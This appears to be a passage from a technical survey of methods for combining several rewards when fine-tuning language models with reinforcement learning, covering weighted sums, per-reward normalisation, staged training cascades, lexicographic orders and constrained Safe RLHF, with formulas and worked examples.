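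Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combine policies' outputs instead of their parameters. They argue that adding rewards makes objectives compete within each update and produces a policy that performs well on none of them. Their method, PRISM, trains one sub-policy for each reward, plus a negative sub-policy that learns from responses that score low on any reward. To choose each token, PRISM adds the reward sub-policies' raw scores, using adjustable weights, and subtracts the negative sub-policy's scores.

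Despite the title, this is close to a weighted sum in theory. If sub-policy $\pi_k$ is the exact optimum for reward $r_k$, and the weights add up to one, then

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted sum, so any advantage of PRISM that doesn't come from the negative sub-policy must come from how training works in practice. The results suggest that these practical effects matter a good deal. In a test of calling software tools, 27.8% of responses were correct after training on the sum, compared with 36.2% with PRISM and 34.8% with PRISM without the negative sub-policy. PRISM needs more computation, since every sub-policy has to process every token.

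### Making a sum behave like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before adding it, so that a high score on one quality makes up less for a low score on another. They count a response as good on some quality if a judge would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$. The transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability, summed over the qualities:

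$$u(x,y) = \sum_{k} \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. If judgements of the different qualities are independent for any given response, $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses:

| Response | Chance of being good on A | Chance of being good on B | Chance of both | Sum of raw scores, relative to the references |
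|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 4.39 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 4.39 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them favours neither response. With the transformed rewards and $\beta = 1$, training makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the lopsided one.

The transformation flattens the reward gradually as a score rises, so it needs no hard threshold. A small rise in a score adds 95% of its size to the reward when the score is three points below the reference, but 5% when it is three points above. So once a response scores well above the reference on one quality, nearly all the remaining reward comes from the others, whereas ALaRM's holistic reward never flattens out in this way.

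However, the "and" in this method is weaker than a logical "and". The transformed reward is still a sum of one function per score, so Fishburn's result applies to it. Suppose that "good" means a 99% chance of beating the reference and "bad" means a 1% chance. Policies P and Q then both average −4.6. The transformation favours balanced responses over lopsided ones, but the average reward still does not depend on how often the two successes coincide.

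Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, which they trained with PPO to be both helpful and harmless. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum won more often than the best of the nine settings they tried for the ordinary weighted sum, whether the policy had moved a short or a long way from its starting point. They attribute the early advantage mainly to the "and" effect, because a policy that has barely moved has had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models. They attribute the larger advantage later on to reduced over-optimisation as well.

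The reference values take over the role of the weights. A lower reference for one quality makes its reward flatten out sooner, leaving more influence to the other. The references also have to vary from prompt to prompt. When the researchers used the same value for every prompt in a test on helpfulness alone, the results were worse than with no transformation, as expected when the zero point of the scores shifts between prompts. In the combined PPO experiment, they set the helpfulness reference for each prompt at the estimated 75th percentile of the starting model's scores. The developer therefore still has to decide what counts as good enough, although a slightly wrong choice does less damage than with a sharp cut-off.

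### Blaming the normalisation

In 2026 several research groups proposed that, when a sum of rewards trains badly, the problem is how GRPO converts the sum into advantages. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example with groups of two responses to a prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The responses in one group have totals of 0 and 1, and those in another have totals of 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is twice as large in the second group, so both groups get advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses). Liu and colleagues argue that the better response in the second group should produce a stronger update because it satisfied two criteria instead of one.

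Their method, *group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation* (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group and only then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

A final step normalises these sums over the whole batch, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before that step, the group with totals of 0 and 1 still has advantages of ±0.7071, because one of the rewards is the same for both responses and contributes nothing. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes ±0.7071, so the advantages are ±1.4142.

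A second example in the paper does not work. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so each has a total of 1. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel and every advantage is zero, as under GRPO.

GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, which in effect changes the reward's weight from $w_k$ to $w_k/\mathrm{std}_k$, separately for each prompt. In a group of 64 responses, a 0-or-1 reward that only one response earns gets about four times the weight of a reward that half of them earn. This can preserve a signal that would be lost in a plain sum. However, the developer's weights no longer fix the trade-off between rewards, and the convexity argument no longer strictly applies because it assumes one set of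 weights throughout.

*BalCapRL* (2026) extends the criticism of GRPO to continuous rewards, since two responses to the same prompt receive the same advantage whenever their weighted sums are equal. This is correct if the weights express what the developer wants, because two responses with equal sums are then equally good.

For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results on a public test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

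| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy | 17.88% | 30.18% | 32.81% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.74% | 76.33% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy | 31.90% | 39.20% | 40.87% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, correct format | 58.37% | 81.64% | 82.23% |

They also tried a simpler remedy, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which gives the two example groups advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. With the smaller model, accuracy was 29.26% and the share of responses in the correct format fell to zero. The correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's, so it may have outweighed the format reward. If so, part of GDPO's benefit comes from putting the rewards on a common scale, which a developer could also do by adjusting the weights. The simpler remedy does not always fail, as Gulhane and Indurthi used it in their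 vision-language experiments.

Other groups have found that GDPO's advantage depends on the task. Liang and colleagues trained the 3B model on tool calling with a third reward, for length. GDPO raised the share of responses in the correct format from 64.4% to 93.8%, but accuracy by the leaderboard's own grading rose only from 51.3% to 52.1%. On science questions, it scored 3.5 points higher than the plain sum with one model, 0.1 higher with another and 0.7 lower with a third. In training for helpfulness and safety, which used learned reward models, it made no improvement.

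*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on programming problems. GDPO and the plain sum scored within 0.2 points of each other for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. At every size, the paper's own method beat the better of the two by 0.8 to 2.6 points. It keeps the plain sum, and therefore the developer's weights, but divides by a quantity that depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated, not on how widely they range.

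This result casts doubt on the original diagnosis. In the two-response example, Hu and colleagues' formula gives advantages of ±0.5 both to the group with totals of 0 and 1 and to the group with totals of 0 and 2. The method that performed best in these tests therefore treats the two groups alike, as GRPO does. Normalisation clearly affects how well a sum trains, but probably not mainly because it removes the distinction between these groups.

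Several of these sums also include conditions. Gulhane and Indurthi apply their length penalty only to incorrect responses, Hu and colleagues reward a program's speed only if it passes every test, and Liu and colleagues later experimented with a length reward given only for correct answers.

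## The case for training in stages

In staged training, a developer can concentrate on one objective at a time, choose settings that suit it and test the policy before going on, whereas with a weighted sum every objective influences every update. The main danger is forgetting. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, sets out two opposite predictions for training skills one after another. Later stages may overwrite what earlier ones taught, or each stage may benefit from starting with a policy that previous stages have improved.

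Researchers have tried to limit forgetting by changing the loss function, by keeping earlier rewards active and by choosing the order of the stages.

### One preference per round

In *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2024, published at AAAI 2025), Lou, Zhang and colleagues train on one preference dimension per round, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. In their data, annotators rank each pair of responses separately on each dimension. Like Lai and colleagues, they object that a single overall ranking depends too much on each annotator's own standards. The usual alternative is a separate reward model for each dimension, but reinforcement learning is hard to keep stable even with one reward model. Their method, SPO, therefore builds on DPO, which needs no reward model.

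Round $n$ starts from the policy of the previous round, $\pi_{n-1}$, and solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_n(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{n-1}) \le H_0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(x,y)\big] \ge H_i \;\text{ for all } i < n$$

The policy should do as well as possible on the new dimension while staying close to its predecessor and keeping its average reward on each earlier dimension above a threshold $H_i$. ALaRM's gate, by contrast, applies to each response.

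The first round has no earlier dimension to protect, so ordinary DPO turns the original model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. For the second round, Lou and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that replaces each constraint with a price:

$$\max_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_2(x,y) + \alpha R_1(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the price of losing reward on the first dimension and $\beta$ the price of moving away from $\pi_1$. The thresholds are constants, so they disappear from the maximisation. What remains is the familiar objective of reward minus a KL penalty, with $R_2 + \alpha R_1$ as the reward and $\pi_1$ as the reference, and it has the familiar solution:

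$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_2(x)}\, \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha R_1(x,y) + R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

As in DPO, the next step is to solve for the reward:

$$R_2 = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} - \alpha R_1 + \beta \log Z_2, \qquad R_1 = \beta \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \beta \log Z_1$$

Both $Z$ terms again cancel in the Bradley-Terry model. Let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the responses that the annotator chose and rejected on the second dimension, and define

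$$\phi_i = \log \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_r \mid x)}$$

This measures how far round $i$ shifted the policy towards $y_c$ and away from $y_r$. The loss for the second round is then

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \phi_2 - \alpha\beta \phi_1\big)$$

When $\alpha = 0$, this is plain DPO starting from $\pi_1$. The extra term adds little computation because $\phi_1$ depends only on two finished models, so a developer can compute it once for each pair and store it.

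### Why disagreement weakens an update

Each training step raises the probability of $y_c$ and lowers that of $y_r$. The size of the step is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\alpha\beta\phi_1 - \beta\phi_2\big)$$

The weight rises if the first round also moved the policy towards $y_c$, which makes $\phi_1$ positive, and falls if the first round favoured $y_r$, which makes $\phi_1$ negative. A pair therefore changes the policy less when the two dimensions favour different responses than when they favour the same one.

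To see the size of this effect, suppose the first-round rewards of two responses differ by 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference. At the start of the second round, $\phi_2$ is zero, and the weights, without the factor $\beta$, are as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Dimensions agree | Dimensions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Lou and colleagues used 0.1 in their main experiments and tried values up to 0.7. At 0.1 the protection is mild. The weight is always positive, so a pair on which the dimensions disagree still pushes the policy against the first dimension, only less strongly.

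The loss also doesn't limit how far training pushes the model in total. If a pair always appears with the same label, the loss keeps falling as $\phi_2$ grows, whatever the value of $\phi_1$. The formula for the optimum assumes that annotators choose each response as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and under that assumption $\phi_2$ would stop at a finite value. With one label per pair, something else has to end training. Lou and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data for each dimension.

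Fixing $\alpha$ also moves the method away from the original constrained problem. A true Lagrange multiplier would be zero if the first reward stayed above the threshold $H_1$ without help, and otherwise as large as necessary to keep it there. A fixed $\alpha$ trades one reward for another at a constant rate, and the first reward can end up on either side of any given threshold. Lou and colleagues also propose a version closer to the original problem, which adjusts $\alpha$ during training to hold the earlier reward near a chosen threshold.

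### What perfect stages would produce

SPO's extra term does not change the fact that ideal stages are equivalent to a single run on a weighted sum. Substituting the first round's optimum, $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 \exp(R_1/\beta)$, into the second round's gives

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha R_1 + R_2}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha) R_1 + R_2}{\beta}\right)$$

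The weighted sum is therefore $(1+\alpha)R_1 + R_2$. This follows from Lou and colleagues' equations, although they do not point it out themselves.

In this ideal case, even plain sequential DPO would keep the first reward at full weight. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 only raises that weight from 1 to 1.1. But in Lou and colleagues' experiments, removing the term sharply reduced helpfulness, so the term must make up for something the ideal case leaves out.

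The same substitution works for more rounds. If every earlier reward has the same weight $\alpha$ in each later round, the $i$-th of $n$ dimensions ends with a total weight of $1 + \alpha(n-i)$. For four rounds and $\alpha = 0.1$, the total weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. The order matters slightly because the earliest dimension receives the most weight, but a developer could choose those weights directly and skip the stages.

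The equivalence also affects how to compare the two approaches fairly. After two rounds the weights add up to 2.1, which is the same as training on a weighted average of the rewards, with shares of 52% and 48%, under a penalty of $\beta/2.1$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 in each round, the matching flat run needs a penalty of about 0.048. Each round penalizes distance from the policy it started with, so a staged policy can move further from the original model than a flat one with the same $\beta$. If an experiment uses the same $\beta$ for both methods and averages the rewards in the flat run, an apparent benefit of staging may come from the weaker effective penalty.

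Any remaining difference must come from finite data, imperfect optimisation or forgetting. A finite dataset does not determine the policy's behaviour on responses outside it, so many policies fit the second round's pairs equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started. Imperfect optimisation can favour training in stages. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from responses it generates, so an earlier stage that makes good responses more common gives the next stage more to learn from.

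A drawback of training in stages is that a model can forget some of what it learned in earlier stages. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applied DPO to helpfulness and harmlessness in turn, and the second stage cut the reward margin on the first objective by 24% in one order and 69% in the other. Some of that loss would occur even in ideal training, because the two objectives favour different responses to some prompts.

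### Adding objectives without dropping any

SPO protects earlier dimensions using stored figures from finished models. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the earlier rewards themselves in use. The researchers trained policies on 15 objectives, including accuracy, creativity, candour and ethical compliance. The large language model Qwen3-235B scored every response on all 15, and they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. They argue that training on so many objectives from the start may let the easy ones dominate or make conflicts worse, while training on single objectives in a rigid sequence may damage behaviour learned earlier.

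STAGE therefore begins with a small set of active objectives, adds others one at a time and never removes any. A score counts towards the reward only once its objective is active. The scorer rates new responses on every active objective, so the reward falls if the policy starts to lose an earlier skill, whereas SPO's stored $\phi_1$ cannot reflect such a loss.

The controller first has to decide on an order. It runs a short probe, 50 steps in the main experiments, with all the objectives active, and records each objective's mean score at the start and end. The relative gain is

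$$g_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{end}} - \mu_i^{\text{start}}}{|\mu_i^{\text{start}}| + 10^{-8}}$$

where the small constant prevents division by zero. The difficulty score combines this gain with $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the objective's scores during the probe:

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{norm}(g_i)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{norm}(\sigma_i)$$

The function "norm" rescales a quantity so that the lowest of the 15 values becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An objective is difficult if its score rises slowly or fluctuates a lot. One weakness of this definition is that a score can also rise little because the policy already does well on the objective. For example, a score that starts at 0.95 can rise by only about 5%.

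STAGE adds the hardest objectives first and keeps them active, so they also receive the most training. In the probe, the hardest group contained creativity, reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity, while the easiest contained helpfulness, question answering, asking for clarification and ethical compliance. The broadest qualities therefore tend to come last in STAGE, whereas ALaRM makes everything else conditional on general quality.

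### When STAGE adds an objective

Within a stage, the controller compares each active objective's mean score in the current batch, $\bar r_t$, with the best batch mean so far in that stage, $\hat r_t$. The shortfall is $\Delta_t = |\bar r_t - \hat r_t|$. The next objective enters when every active objective passes two tests:

$$\Delta_t < \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \Delta_s < \epsilon_c$$

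The first test, the *instantaneous stability gate*, blocks the change if the current batch is well below the best one. The second, the *windowed stability gate*, adds up the shortfalls over the last $W$ batches, so one good batch after several poor ones is not enough to pass. Unlike ALaRM's gate, these gates switch a reward on for all responses at once.

An invented example illustrates the tests with one active objective, $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\epsilon_c = 0.03$ and a window of three batches.

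| Batch | Mean score | Best so far | Shortfall | Sum over window | Both tests passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.04 | No |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |

The rule works as intended for batches 3 to 6, but not for the first two rows. The first batch of a stage is always the best so far, so it passes both tests, and the rule followed literally would add a new objective after every batch. Tong and colleagues report uneven intervals between additions, so their program presumably applies a further condition, such as a minimum stage length. Even then, the second row would be a problem. A score that sets a new record in every batch has no shortfall, so a policy that is still improving fast passes the same tests as one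 that has settled.

The tests also set no minimum standard, so a consistently poor policy passes them. Tong and colleagues note that the gates measure stability, not mastery, and they suggest adding absolute thresholds in future work.

If the scores never settle, training adds the next objective once it reaches a patience limit. Tong and colleagues tried limits of 15, 30 and 100 steps and chose 100 for the main results. The run lasted at most 600 steps, so the limit alone would have brought the policy only as far as its sixth objective. The stability gates must therefore have triggered many of the additions.

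### How STAGE weights the active objectives

STAGE combines the active scores $\tilde r_i$ with weights that change from response to response:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,1-\tilde r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,1-\tilde r_j}}, \qquad R = \sum_i w_i\, \tilde r_i$$

Lower scores receive more weight. A response that scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two objectives has weights of 0.35 and 0.65, which give it a reward of 0.51. A response that scores 0.6 on both has a reward of 0.6. A plain average would rate them equally. The incentive to raise the lower score is stronger than the weights alone would make it, because the weights shift as the scores change. For the first response, a small improvement in the 0.3 adds 3.6 times as much reward as the same improvement in the 0.9.

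This resembles how Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made a sum behave more like a logical AND, but the effect is limited because all scores lie between 0 and 1, so no weight can be more than $e$ (about 2.7) times another. STAGE never drops the first objective, but with all 15 active, each has a weight of roughly one fifteenth, so the first objective's share of the reward falls from 100% to about 7%.

In the last stage all 15 rewards are active, as they would be in a flat run with the same adaptive weights. If that stage reached its optimum, with any penalty measured from the original model, the earlier stages would not affect the final model. STAGE therefore depends entirely on the claim that the order in which rewards are introduced changes the model a limited training run produces.

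### A cascade from general to specialised skills

SPO and STAGE apply different rewards to much the same kind of prompt. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompts as well as the rewards. The NVIDIA team trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate example responses and then through five stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which uses a general reward model trained on preference comparisons. The other four cover instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering.

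Because the prompts differ, these stages affect one another, for good or bad, only through the parameters they share.

The case for a cascade is partly practical. A program can check a mathematical answer almost at once, but testing generated code takes longer because the code has to run. Checking one batch of code took 1,172 seconds, or 416 after the team ran the checks asynchronously. In a mixed batch, the mathematics results would be held up until the code checks finished. Separate stages also allow different settings for each kind of task. The limit on response length was 12,000 tokens for RLHF, rose from 24,000 to 40,000 during mathematics, and was between 44,000 and 48,000 for programming. A reward of −1 for switching languages in the middle of a solution worked in mathematics but harmed coding, so the team used 0 there.

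Wang and colleagues first trained models on mathematics and programming before RLHF, then reversed the order. Before reinforcement learning, small and medium-sized models failed to finish 15–20% of their solutions to a set of competition problems within 32,000 tokens. RLHF made responses less wordy and repetitive, so more of the model's reasoning fitted within the length limit. Models that had been through RLHF started mathematics training at a higher level and needed fewer steps. The general reward thus prepares the model for the specific ones, much like the first of the two sub-tasks in ALaRM.

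The team kept mathematics and programming prompts out of the RLHF stage because a learned reward model is less reliable on them than an automatic check. In early experiments, including the mathematics prompts lowered scores on a mathematics competition by 2%.

Instruction following comes second because it temporarily harms reasoning. It shortens the model's reasoning and makes its outputs less varied. The later mathematics and programming stages, which sample more randomly, restore the variety. Mathematics comes before programming as a warm-up that also improves general reasoning. Software engineering comes last because it is the most specialised task.

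### A gate inside a stage

The instruction-following stage needed a gate of its own. A simple program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a limit of 300 words, but a badly written summary can obey that limit too. Training on this check alone damaged the general quality that RLHF had built up. For models that always reason before answering, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two rewards:

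$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma\big(z(x,y)\big) & \text{if the response obeys every instruction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the general reward model's score, normalised within the group of responses to the same prompt. Responses that follow the instructions get a reward between 1 and 2, and all others get 0. The order of priority is the reverse of ALaRM's. The sigmoid also applies once to the whole response, so the policy cannot gain extra reward by adding sentences, which it can do in ALaRM.

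The team found a simpler solution for models that can answer with or without visible reasoning. They ran RLHF in both modes but instruction-following training only in the mode without reasoning, where they thought the policy was less likely to exploit the checker. Results were much worse when they put instruction-following training before RLHF.

### Why the team expected little forgetting

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why reinforcement learning in stages should cause less forgetting than imitation in stages. First, the policy learns from its own responses, so it keeps producing old behaviour as long as that behaviour earns reward. Second, the training raises expected reward without forcing the policy to match exact target texts, which leaves more of its existing behaviour unchanged. Third, the rewards overlap, because fewer errors and less padding help in almost every domain. Fourth,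 they designed the cascade to keep the prompts of different stages as distinct as possible and to move from general to specialised skills, so that generic behaviour would not overwrite specialised skills.

The first two reasons are weaker than they appear. During the programming stage the policy generates only programs, so training maintains an earlier skill only if programming uses it, and the reward would not fall if conversational quality declined. Keeping the prompts distinct prevents two rewards from conflicting over the same kind of response, but it also removes any rehearsal of the earlier skill.

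The overlap between rewards is a stronger argument for training in stages, and results from Wang and colleagues partly support it. RLHF improved mathematics and programming scores without any prompts from either field. But it lowered strict instruction-following scores by 12 to 21 points, which they attribute to similar prompts and conflicting rewards. They accept that forgetting can occur under those conditions.

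They also removed the KL penalty from every stage, so no term in the objective ties a stage to its starting policy. The formula that makes ideal stages equivalent to a weighted sum therefore doesn't apply. The model retains what it learned in earlier stages through shared parameters, overlapping rewards and the limited length of each stage.

### General preferences move to the middle

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the training stages for NVIDIA's next model, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token.

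| Position | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General preferences (RLHF) | Instruction following |
| 2 | Instruction following | Science questions, tool use and structured output, mixed |
| 3 | Mathematics | Distillation from earlier versions |
| 4 | Competitive programming | General preferences (RLHF) |
| 5 | Software engineering | Long texts |
| 6 | – | Competitive programming |
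| 7 | – | Software engineering |

Yang and colleagues write that the best training order "is not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves. Better imitation data and more complex tasks had changed their model's behaviour, so they looked for a new order. Their rule of thumb is to minimise harmful interference between domains while training the most important ones thoroughly.

This rule explains RLHF's new place in the sequence. Instruction-following training still lowered general preference scores, but RLHF now had almost no effect on instruction following. Putting instruction following first let the team maximise it without a general reward model and repair the damage to preference scores later. This order also produced a version of the model that could serve as a teacher in the distillation stage.

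The change in RLHF's side effects has several possible causes. Wang and colleagues had predicted that a stronger reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging would reduce the damage to instruction following, and the second model was trained with one. But its RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps, compared with about 800 for the first model, and was the only reinforcement learning stage for which Yang and colleagues report a KL penalty. A shorter stage with a penalty would probably have reduced the damage even with the old reward model.

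### Repairing what the stages lose

Yang and colleagues no longer rely on the order alone to prevent forgetting. They report that a well-designed cascade reduces it but that abilities still drift as the number of tasks grows. So they added *multi-domain on-policy distillation*, in which the policy learns from earlier versions of itself. The policy, or student, writes a response, and a teacher chosen for that type of prompt assigns a probability to each token. The token's advantage is

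$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student does, training raises the student's probability for that token. If the teacher assigns a lower one, training lowers it. Each token therefore receives its own signal, unlike in GRPO. The stage usually converged within 40 to 50 steps.

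The main experiments used three teachers. One came from the preceding reinforcement learning stages, and another from a separate RLHF run on the starting model. The third, for mathematics, was the starting model before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that the first two stages had weakened the model's mathematical ability.

The second cascade is also less strictly sequential than the first. Its second stage mixes three kinds of task, because the team saw no loss on any benchmark when training them together and the tasks took similar amounts of time to check. The team kept the long-text stage separate after finding that adding other tasks to it harmed unrelated abilities.

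### Choosing an order by measurement

Other developers have put general behaviour at the end. The cascade in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) begins with three stages that emphasise reasoning with checkable answers and finishes with chat, style and instruction following. In that last stage, the instruction-following parts again combine a reward model's score with a gate on obeying the instructions. Developers have now trained on general preferences at the start, in the middle and at the end, so putting them first looks like a choice that suited particular models.

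Under the more general interference rule, the stage that does more damage to the other's results should come first. Suppose instruction-following training lowers preference scores by 5 points, while preference training lowers instruction-following scores by 1. If the effects simply add up, the model loses 1 point when preference training comes last and 5 when instruction-following training comes last.

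*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models in stages to negotiate. It measures how training in each environment changes performance in the others and uses the resulting transfer matrix to order the stages. The effects are strongly directional, so training on A may help B while training on B harms A. As a check, the study also tested a random order, which scored 0.584, and one that deliberately reversed the main principles, which scored 0.562.

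Measuring each domain's effect on every other takes effort, since five domains have 20 cross-effects. The measurements also describe the model only at the time of testing. If the effects depend on the model's current behaviour, as Yang and colleagues found between their two cascades, an early stage can change the effects of later ones, and a developer may have to measure again partway through training.

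## The case for a strict order of priority

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can always offset a loss on another. For some pairs of objectives, developers reject any such trade-off. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, argue that good presentation cannot make up for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, consider a user who asks what to do about thoughts of self-harm. The response must above all be harmless, but a stock refusal may feel dismissive, so helpfulness matters too. They want a model to reach a set standard of trustworthiness before its helpfulness counts at all.

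### Strict orders and thresholds

*Lexicographic optimisation* takes the objectives one at a time. *Lexicographic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* defines the goal as a policy that maximises the first reward and, among all the policies that do so, also maximises the second, and so on down the list:

$$\Pi_1 = \arg\max_{\pi} J_1(\pi), \qquad \Pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} J_2(\pi), \qquad \dots$$

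Here $J_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward on objective $i$. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, used a fixed order of this general kind to compare policies on several criteria. They thought the approach was most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and someone wants the one that is best on another criterion.

Language models rarely meet that condition, because reward model scores almost never tie exactly. A strict order would therefore rank nearly all policies by the first objective alone. A relaxed version, *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, creates ties by capping the first objective at a threshold $\tau$. Policies are compared on $\min(J_1, \tau)$, so all those that reach the threshold count as equal and are ranked by the second objective. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) links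 the idea of a minimum value for a criterion to the work of Gábor and colleagues.

The same rules can compare single responses. In this invented example, three rules choose three different winners:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Plain sum | Strict order | Order with a safety threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.19 | **first** | second |
| Careful advice | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | second | **first** |
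| Risky advice | 0.80 | 1.00 | **1.80** | third | third |

The strict order ranks the refusal first because it scores 0.04 higher on safety, a difference that is probably smaller than the scorer's error. With the threshold, the two safer responses both count as safe enough, so the careful advice ranks first because it is more helpful. Doubling the weight on safety would also put the careful advice first, but a response that scored 0.88 for safety and 1.00 for helpfulness would then beat it despite falling below the threshold.

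Older work on reinforcement learning had another reason to use thresholds. *gTLO* (2022) points out that weighted sums reach only the convex parts of the efficient frontier. This matters less for language models, whose achievable average rewards form a convex set. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains that earlier thresholded methods were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which breaks a long decision problem into single steps, does not apply to them. A developer who compares complete responses from a language model avoids much of this difficulty, because they do not need to break the order of priority into steps.

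### Floors under average scores

Constrained training maximises one objective while holding others to a limit. The best-known example for language models is *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains a reward model $r$ on judgements of helpfulness and a separate *cost model* $c$ on judgements of harm. It then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

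This constrained problem is close to a thresholded order with harmlessness first, as long as some policy can meet the limit. When none can, the constrained problem has no solution, while a thresholded order still prefers the least harmful policy.

As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, training replaces the constraint with a price $\lambda$ and maximises the average of $r - \lambda(c - d)$, adjusting $\lambda$ along the way. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, gives the adjustment rule:

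$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C$$

$J_C$ is a moving average of the cost minus the limit, and $\alpha$ is a step size. If $J_C$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, one step raises the multiplier $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.05, or from 5 to 6.4. Once the average cost falls below the limit, $J_C$ turns negative and $\lambda$ decreases. Training also divides the objective by $1 + \lambda$, so cost has half the total weight at $\lambda = 1$ and five sixths at $\lambda = 5$.

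At any moment, then, the policy trains on a weighted sum, and the constraint is a way to find the weight. Developers decide how much harm is acceptable instead of how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth, and many will find that easier.

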